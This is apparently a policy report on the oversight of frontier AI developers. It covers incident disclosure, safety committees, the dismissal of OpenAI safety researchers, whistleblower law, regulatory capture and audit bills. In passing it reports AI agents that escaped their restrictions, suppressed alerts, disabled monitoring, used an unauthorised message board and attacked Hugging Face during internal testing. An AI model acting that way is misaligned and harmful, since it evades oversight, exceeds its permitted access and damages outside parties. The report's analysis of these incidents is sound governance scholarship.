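Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the evidence each side must hand over before trial could provide a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could prevent that, and OpenAI could argue that some of the material is legally privileged. Its technical report describes the security firm CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel", an arrangement companies often use to keep an investigator's work confidential.

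### Did voluntary disclosure work?

Defenders of voluntary disclosure can point out that the companies supplied much of this information themselves. OpenAI found the Australian breach in its own records, and Anthropic announced three break-ins at once. In its technical report, OpenAI disclosed the embarrassing decision on 27 June to let the test continue. In October, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which an outside victim could hardly have discovered.

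A less flattering explanation is that the companies may have begun disclosing incidents because Hugging Face had gone public first. Every dated disclosure in the table came on or after 16 July, when Hugging Face announced its incident. Yet Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents break out of their restrictions in May. Anthropic may not have noticed its cases until July, but OpenAI had already noticed some of its own and published them only after one of its agents' victims had gone public.

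Legal pressure grew alongside the disclosures. City & State PA (2026) reported in August that a coalition of 15 states was demanding more transparency from OpenAI. California opened a formal investigation, and its Attorney General's Office announced at the end of September that it had served a subpoena on the company (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The figure of more than 80 losses of control became public through the lawsuit that followed, not through an OpenAI announcement.

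Outside detection therefore seems to have prompted the disclosures, although it doesn't explain how much they revealed. OpenAI could have admitted the attack on Hugging Face and said little else. It may have published more because it thought the industry needed to know or because it expected investigators to find out anyway, and the dates are consistent with either motive.

California's lawsuit drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so lawyers at rival companies might advise publishing less. Courts and regulators could reduce this risk by punishing concealment more severely than promptly reported incidents. They would still need to penalise the underlying carelessness, or a developer could keep running dangerous tests as long as it reported any incidents quickly.

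### The incidents missing from the record

These cases don't show what share of incidents developers disclose, because the record omits those they kept secret or never noticed. xAI, for example, is missing from the table. It may have had no such incident, failed to notice one, or not disclosed one. The delays in the table are also probably shorter than the usual delay, since a list compiled in November 2026 can't include a June incident that a developer will discover only in 2027.

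Officials could estimate the number of missing incidents by comparing a developer's private list with the incidents outsiders have found independently. Suppose the developer lists 80 incidents and outsiders have found ten. If eight of the ten are on the developer's list, the list probably covers about 80% of all incidents, which suggests a total of about 100. If only two are on it, the total is probably nearer 400. The method assumes that outsiders are equally likely to find any incident. In practice they mostly find the ones that reach other people's computers, so officials would learn little about incidents that stay inside the company, even from a large overlap. Officials would also need the developer's full list, and California alleges that OpenAI has refused to give details of its own.

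## Boards, safety committees and whistleblowers inside the company

Employees usually witness even the incidents that never become public. An engineer who sees an agent disable its monitor can tell a manager, who can tell a safety team, which can tell the chief executive and eventually the board. Someone at each step decides whether to pass the news on, and management appoints most of those people.

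Sometimes a warning never reaches the top, as happened in May 2026 when OpenAI's staff first saw its agents using an unauthorised message board. In other cases, executives hear the warning and carry on. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats, which says that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the launches on schedule. The letter's account is second-hand, taken from The New York Times. If it is right, a better hotline wouldn't have helped, because the warning had already reached executives who cared more about the schedule, and only the board could have overruled them.

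### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of staff and a Safety and Security Committee of directors. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the company had put all its safety governance under the staff group. Under the safety framework OpenAI published that month, the group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The directors can ask for information and reverse a decision.

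The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appoints the committee. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general said the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but attends its meetings as an observer. This gives the chair some distance from management, though at the time nearly all the Foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board.

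These formal powers are strong, but the committee can use them only if it knows about a problem. It has an obvious chance to step in at a launch, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any launch decision. Outsiders also hear little about what the committee does. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) had to write to Sam Altman to ask when the committee learned of the breaches and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

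OpenAI's history also gives directors a reason to be cautious, because it suggests that a board's legal power to remove a chief executive may be of little use if the staff would leave with him. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts that the board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and that 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him. He returned, and rejoined the board in March 2024 after an investigation that reportedly gave employees no confidential way to share information with the investigators.

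The staff who would brief the directors have also changed often. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months, according to The Next Web. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and Sandhini Agarwal, who had earlier chaired the Safety Advisory Group. People leave for many reasons, but a committee that depends on staff for information loses some of it when experienced people go.

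### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up in 2023. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets its trustees elect some of the company's directors and, over time, a majority of the board. The trustees own no Anthropic shares themselves. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors.

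The trustees are entitled to notice of some actions that could significantly change the company, and they can elect directors who would oppose a dangerous model launch, but they can't veto a launch directly. Electing directors is a slow way to stop a launch planned for next week, but it could matter more in the long run than a power to delay one product, because directors can replace the chief executive.

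According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust, a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The company called this a failsafe for an experimental structure. That is reasonable, since trustees can make mistakes and nobody elects them, but it also means that the trustees stay independent only as long as the largest investors allow it.

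Neither company's structure requires its overseers to tell the public what they have learned. A director or trustee who receives a worrying report can press management, vote or resign, but normally has to keep the details confidential.

### Internal audit

Directors who don't want to rely on management's account can use internal audit, a function inside the company that examines whether its controls work and reports to the board instead of the managers it examines. Internal audit is standard at listed companies and banks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what it might look like at a frontier developer. A chief audit executive would draw up an audit plan based on the company's risks, and the board would approve it.

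The auditors could examine the model, the systems around it and the company's governance. They would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect the model's real behaviour, whether logs and alerts would catch an agent breaking out, and whether the right people get the right information and can stop a launch. Gomez and colleagues think findings about models go out of date fastest and findings about governance last longest. But an audit of governance alone can be misleading. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented policies for handling incidents and still failed to patch known vulnerabilities.

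Internal auditors have some advantages over outside evaluators. In principle they can see everything, they don't have to take secrets off the premises, and they can come back to check that managers fixed a problem. Even a "rapid" review, as Gomez and colleagues use the term, would take six to eight weeks, while METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI. With six to eight weeks, an internal auditor might have traced why the warning in May never reached the people responsible for incident response.

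Internal auditors work for the company they audit, and their report goes to a board that may keep it private. Gomez and colleagues note that outsiders may see this as "marking one's own homework". An auditor recruited from the safety team may also end up assessing controls they helped design, so the paper suggests a cooling-off period. Hiring an outside firm solves some of these problems, but it exposes more secrets and creates a new conflict of interest if the firm also sells the company consulting or software. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent audit chief who brings in outside specialists.

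Internal audit can give a board better information, but it can't replace outside audit. If the directors ignored a danger, the internal auditors would be reporting the failure to the people responsible for it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

Employees can bypass all these bodies by speaking publicly, but former OpenAI employees once risked losing a great deal of money if they criticised the company. The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had asked staff to sign non-disparagement agreements tied to their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his equity to stay free to speak. After some resistance, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements.

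Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, credited the company for this but pointed out that staff might still fear being fired and sued. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reported that whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that summer that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI's spokesperson cited an anonymous "integrity hotline".

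The change helped former employees more than employees who wanted to stay. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, as saying that human resources formally warned him for sharing a security memo with the board. The main official reason for his dismissal was that he had shared a different document with outside researchers. If his account is accurate, OpenAI punished an employee for telling the directors something they needed to know.

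### The dismissals of October 2026

Two years later OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers in a dispute about outside contacts. Tomek Korbak was the company's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had helped start the campaign to slow, or "pace", frontier AI development.

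The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and in August helped write a similar one, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Korbak meanwhile argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, and messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted app.

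On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, the company called them to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The dismissals became public on 1 October.

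Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason in her case was her access to an executive's email. She had once needed the access for work and had asked OpenAI to remove it almost a year earlier. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't a problem, which makes the complaint against Wang even less clear.

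On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two of OpenAI's advisory bodies. They denied being the source for The Information and asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to stay open to outside researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outsiders, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", according to Zvi.

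OpenAI says the three fired employees broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. It told NPR, in a story KJZZ ran as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, that they had broken the policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. It told the Journal that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals.

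OpenAI had good reason to keep a new model's design secret, and even Anthropic's agreement with METR puts model architectures off limits. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company's security staff had reason to be nervous. If the researchers did pass on details of the design, many companies would have dismissed them.

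OpenAI hasn't publicly shown that the three researchers mishandled information. It hasn't said what information each of them allegedly mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. It also hasn't identified any of them as the source of the leak, and Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information. The researchers haven't proved that the dismissals were retaliation either. Their safety campaigning shortly beforehand makes retaliation plausible, but OpenAI had tolerated similar criticism from them for months. The company may also have a legitimate reason not to discuss employees' conduct in public. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni himself allowed for a less sinister explanation, a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

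They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far, and in November OpenAI signed an agreement with METR and three other evaluators. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared and why that justified dismissing them.

### Why evaluators need staff who can talk

The dismissals matter to outside evaluation whichever side is right. Evaluators can ask for a log only if they know it exists, and employees are often the people who know. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but some employees probably did become more careful after three people who worked with outsiders lost their jobs without a public explanation.

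Suppose 20 employees know about a serious problem and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If they decide independently, the evaluator has about an 88% chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each employee's chance to 2%, the evaluator's chance falls to about 33%. When only three employees know, it falls from about 27% to 6%. Fear therefore reduces the chance of disclosure proportionally more when fewer people know about a problem, and those problems are also the ones an evaluator is least likely to find alone.

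A company can discourage staff from talking to evaluators without intending to. Even if it dismisses someone for a good reason, the remaining staff may still conclude that talking to evaluators is dangerous. But a company that wants to hide something from its evaluators has a powerful way to do it, because it controls the careers of the employees who could tell them. This gives it a form of control over the audit, even if the contract gives the evaluator full freedom to publish.

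Written rules would be an easy way to reduce the fear. OpenAI could list the subjects that staff may discuss with an embedded evaluator, how they may do so, and the few secrets they must never share. Employees could then speak freely about everything else, and outsiders would more readily accept a dismissal for breaking the rules.

### What the law protects

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, doubts that the law would help an employee who confides in a private evaluator. In comments quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. The table compares California's SB 53, EU law and a federal bill.

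| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection for reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Proposed in Congress in May 2025, not law |
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Current and former employees and contractors |
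| Protected recipients | California's attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate | The company's own channel, the AI Office and other authorities; the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors and internal investigators |
| Private evaluator | No | Not normally | No |

SB 53 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made the report a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. This channel is useful when a manager would prefer to keep a concern from the board. However, the Act protects only a small group of staff, so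 an engineer in another department who discovers a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Nolan concludes that the three OpenAI researchers probably wouldn't qualify for legal protection. That seems right for anything they told METR or Greenblatt, but their internal warnings may qualify. SB 53 can protect reports to superiors, and Balesni says he took his concerns to a senior executive and a board member. The researchers would have to show that their warnings concerned a specific and substantial danger, and a general argument against future model designs might not be enough. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

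In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a confidential online channel for people who work with a model developer to report suspected breaches of the AI Act. The Whistleblower Directive prohibits retaliation against them. It also protects people who go public if, for example, they first reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if the danger is imminent. Talking privately to an outside evaluator such as METR counts as neither a report to the authorities nor a public disclosure. But the directive lets a company appoint a third party to run its internal reporting channel, so a developer could give an evaluator that role. It is doubtful that these rules would be much help to an employee whom an American company dismisses in San Francisco.

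Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and the Senate referred it to committee. It would protect reports of dangers to public safety even if the company had broken no law, and companies couldn't make staff sign the protection away. Employees could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Like California's, its list of who can receive protected reports leaves out private evaluators.

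An employee who tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about a catastrophic danger is probably protected under SB 53, because the Center is part of the federal government. An employee who tells METR the same thing isn't, even if METR works on site and knows far more about the model. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. A good argument for his view is that any group can call itself a safety organisation, and a broad rule could protect people who give away a model's design.

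A narrower rule could avoid most of that risk by protecting staff only when they speak to an evaluator the company has already admitted, and only about the subject that evaluator is there to examine. It would probably have covered Korbak's conversations with METR about the Hugging Face attack, but probably not Balesni's discussions with Greenblatt about future model designs.

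## Regulatory capture and market advantage

Legislators would have to pass such a rule, and AI companies lobby them. A developer may gain more by influencing the rules directly than by controlling what outsiders learn about the company. Economists have argued for more than fifty years about how companies turn regulation to their advantage, and their theories point to different dangers in AI.

### Three theories of how companies gain from regulation

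In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and mainly serves that industry rather than the public. Because cash subsidies attract new firms that want a share, he expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter. The American airline regulator, for example, had by then not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He argued that voters put up with such arrangements because they can't vote on every issue and must leave most decisions to representatives with wide discretion.

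Stigler tested his theory on the truck weight limits of the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks. States with longer average rail hauls, where trucks threatened the railroads less, allowed heavier trucks. So did states with more trucks on farms and states with better roads. The finding about roads could equally reflect concern for the public, since heavy trucks damage poor roads, which is why Stigler included road quality. His data suggest that railroads influenced the limits, but they are weak evidence for a claim about regulation in general. A ProMarket essay published fifty years after Stigler's article lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness.

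No American law lets officials decide who may train a frontier model, so AI developers lack the control over entry by new rivals that Stigler thought industries would seek.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole traced capture to private information in a 1991 paper. In their model, a legislature relies on an agency to find out a company's true costs. Suppose a company could complete a project for $10 million, but the legislature, not knowing this, would pay $30 million. If the agency discovers the lower figure and reports it, the company loses $20 million. The company would therefore offer the agency up to $20 million, in money or favours, to stay silent. The agency can hide what it learned but can't invent evidence. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for reporting, or by changing the payment rules so that the company gains less from the agency's silence.

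Like this agency, an AI evaluator can leave out a finding, and the favour it hopes for in return may be continued access. The model also implies that an industry has more influence when it knows much more than the legislature, as the frontier AI industry plainly does.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 why a company might welcome a costly rule. A company that cuts prices to drive out a competitor loses money at once and may never recover it, whereas raising the competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the competitor survives. Suppose a rule adds $1 per customer to a large company's costs and $4 to those of its smaller competitors. If the competitors then raise their prices by $3, the large company can do the same and earn an extra $2 per customer.

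Such uneven effects are common. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports economist Sam Peltzman's view that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far more easily than small innovators, and that the 2010 banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market. These rules may still have been worthwhile, and their effects don't show that anyone designed them to hurt small firms.

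### What counts as proof of capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that scholars have been too quick to infer a rule's purpose from its effects. It criticises a study that found American workplace safety and environmental rules cost small firms relatively more, and concluded that large firms were using the rules against them. Almost any regulation redistributes money, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some.

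They define regulatory capture as regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture should show three things:

1. a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one specific enough that evidence or argument could prove it wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
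3. intent and action by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift.

In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. He expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while coming to share the railroads' views. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it only records a prediction by someone with a stake in the matter. It doesn't establish that the commission did what Olney expected.

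A memo like Olney's from an AI company would be embarrassing, but it would fail the test for the same reason. Philip Wallach, quoted in Democracy Journal, calls this kind of definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring intent may make them miss some real cases, but they consider false alarms more common at present.

Regulatory capture can be weak or strong. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better served by abolishing the rules or replacing them completely. So even convincing evidence that AI companies have weakened an audit law wouldn't by itself justify repealing it.

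### How AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed experts about the ways in which industry could capture American AI policy. Across 17 interviews, the experts most often named these channels:

| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
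| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Company-controlled audits and incident reports fit best under information management, which came up in about half the interviews. Even a channel mentioned in every interview may have little effect on policy. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasize some goals. Rules that keep competitors out were apparently a smaller concern, so these experts worried more about companies escaping regulation than acquiring it in Stigler's sense.

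*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, counts 249 instances of what it calls capture mechanisms. The most common categories were influence over how people talk and think about AI, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contested readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The arguments that most often accompanied these mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest requires restraint. The catalogue of methods is useful, but much of it wouldn't count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because breaking a copyright law doesn't change the law and a company that argues publicly against a rule may be right.

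Officials' dependence on companies for expertise is harder to dismiss. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and legislators who know they don't understand it turn to those companies for advice. Placing company staff in government is an obvious remedy, but von Knebel points out that it creates a revolving door between the two even as it builds expertise. Capture through dependence on expertise resembles the problem Laffont and Tirole described and can happen without bribes.

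*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator but states that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules that protect them from competition. It predicts that a regulator would also face pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies. These groups might want stricter rules than AI developers do, which would make it harder for the developers to control the regulator.

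The developers also spend money on opposing sides of politics. Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its initial backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who want stronger safeguards. Carpenter and Moss's test allows for action by only part of an industry, but it is harder to tell whose intent a law reflects when companies are on both sides.

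### Who supported the audit bills

Audit bills are the best place to apply the test, because the drafts are public and the companies took positions. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025 did not include this requirement. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, as Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued for nationwide rules instead. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was removed during months of negotiations that featured "heavy industry influence", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights'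 *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois kept its audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour. Several trade groups said the audit was premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. One of them, NetChoice (2026), added that neither companies nor auditors could meaningfully measure an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". Google, xAI and Meta didn't immediately reply when a reporter asked for their views (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*).

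Late amendments to SB 315 clarified who may carry out an audit, protected proprietary information, moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the law creates no civil liability. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that the amendments followed requests from the state's emergency agency, the nonprofit Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but it isn't clear who asked for what. Anthropic may have wanted the delay, or it may only have wanted stricter rules on auditors, which would point to a quite different motive.

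OpenAI told legislators that the bill would help create a national standard while letting smaller companies thrive. A single set of rules would save OpenAI money, but it would also be easier for officials to enforce, so the company's interest and the public's may coincide. OpenAI's support would look more self-interested if the company also wanted protection from lawsuits. FeedBagel's *Illinois Passes SB 315, Requiring Third-Party Safety Audits for Major AI Labs*, a page from a news aggregator, lists a report that OpenAI backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would limit developers' liability for serious harms. Under both bills, a developer would pay for an annual audit but no longer risk very large damages.

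Anthropic has asked for rules that would reduce its control over how it is audited. In June 2026 it proposed requiring evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer, letting them publish their concerns about the developer's conduct, and paying them from government or pooled funds. A company that wanted only a flattering audit would have little reason to suggest this, but a company gives up little by making a proposal until it becomes law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants the government to block the release of models that fail safety tests, which could become the control over entry that Stigler described. The public-interest explanation fits Anthropic's conduct at least as well as the self-interested one, but its positions alone are not enough to determine which is right.

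Illinois isn't a good example of capture. The state previously required no audit, and the law added a modest one that checks a company against its own published safety framework. Industry influence may have kept the requirement modest, but the public is probably still better off with it. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania told Schweikert that the main question is whether such laws lead to stronger ones or lock in low standards.

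New York comes closer to meeting the test. Policy moved away from outside audits, and the industry evidently took part in the negotiations. It is still uncertain whether audits were in the public interest at that point. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested measuring the public interest by the statutes that elected officials have passed. That works well when an agency departs from its statute, but less well when companies influence the statute itself. A better measure might be whether audits were feasible, because the trade groups said they weren't. If Illinois gets useful audits in 2028, New York could probably have had them too, and the case for capture will be stronger. It would be weak capture at most, since New York still has a reporting law with penalties.

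In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have protected developers from injury lawsuits if a private body had certified their AI. The bill's sponsor, the policy nonprofit Fathom, considered itself one of only a handful of organisations qualified to become such a body, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The attorney general couldn't have modified a certifier's plan, and each certifier would have audited its own independence. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill.

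By July 2026 the bill no longer included the immunity. Under the amendments then proposed, a court could consider an audit but wouldn't have to treat it as conclusive. Newsom later signed the bill, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the resulting framework as voluntary. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* makes the fair point that developers can easily accept a voluntary framework. Yet in July the trade association TechNet opposed the bill outright, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. Would-be auditors also have a financial interest in audit laws, whether or not developers support them.

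### What a $5 million audit would cost

Audit laws could protect the largest developers from competition if smaller companies can't afford to comply. Suppose an annual audit costs $5 million regardless of the company's size. That is 1% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. If both have a profit margin of 10%, the audit costs the smaller company a tenth of its profit and the larger one a thousandth.

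The difference doesn't automatically let the larger company raise its prices. In Salop and Scheffman's argument, competitors charge more because each sale costs them more. But an annual audit costs the same however many customers a company serves, so a smaller developer has little immediate reason to raise its prices. It may instead invest less, leave the market or never enter. An audit would probably cost less at a company with fewer models and simpler systems, which would narrow the difference.

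Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, told Illinois legislators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. But the audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can presumably hire lawyers. Size exemptions are common in regulated industries. Stigler found that under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. He thought politics gave small firms more influence than they would have in an unregulated market. The worry about AI audits is nearly the opposite, that they will favor large companies.

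An exemption can discourage a company from growing just past the threshold. The company would pay nothing for an audit with revenue just under $500 million, but the full $5 million with slightly more. If it keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as profit, it needs another $25 million in revenue to pay for the audit. Between $500 million and $525 million, it would make less profit than it did just below the threshold, so it might delay a contract to avoid crossing it. A developer growing by 5% a year would spend about a year in that range. One that doubles its revenue every year would pass through in less than four weeks, so the threshold probably won't deter many fast-growing AI companies. Legislators could remove most of the incentive to stay below the threshold by phasing in the cost as revenue rises.

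Kudon also argued that $500 million will soon be a modest sum in AI. If he is right, more companies will need audits, but evaluators are scarce and already know the leading developers. A new developer might wait months for an auditor while its larger competitors renew existing contracts. This is speculative, since Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, but such a delay is a more plausible barrier to entry than a $5 million bill.

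### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Amodei proposed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground unsafe aircraft, as a model for AI regulation. The FAA's heavy reliance on Boeing, a company it supervised, is also well documented. The agency's oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX failed before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people in total.

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of this work on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role. Boeing paid them and controlled their careers, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

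Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in 2016, but key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing badly wanted to avoid a requirement for simulator training, partly because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed it.

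The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes how this pressure affected the Boeing employees authorised to certify the aircraft. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it. In an early simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unwantedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some authorised employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

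The hidden test result is a case of concealment, which can mislead even a regulator that has not been captured. The committee also reported conduct closer to capture, in which FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, including on protection for the 737 MAX's rudder cables.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it and review the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before delegating their certification. The law prohibits managers from interfering with authorised employees and requires manufacturers to disclose information about safety-critical systems. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's new structure had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation, because managers could still influence matters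 such as pay.

Frontier developers have more freedom than Boeing had, since no American regulator has to approve their releases. METR's embedded evaluators are more independent than Boeing's authorised employees were, because the developer doesn't pay them, but the staff they rely on for information face much the same pressures as Boeing's engineers. Boeing's experience also suggests that weak oversight can hurt the company. It helped Boeing get the 737 MAX into service quickly, but regulators then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, which cost Boeing many billions of dollars.

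### Which kinds of entrenchment have evidence behind them

The advantage to companies with the best evidence is freedom from regulation. Legislators in California and New York dropped audit requirements, and the White House scaled back its plan to give the government early access to new models. Industry pressure probably contributed, at least in New York. But these are examples of lobbying, and none shows that a clean report persuaded an official to hold back. In 2026, evidence from outside investigations and companies' own disclosures often led officials to act. California, for example, drew on OpenAI's admissions when it sued the company.

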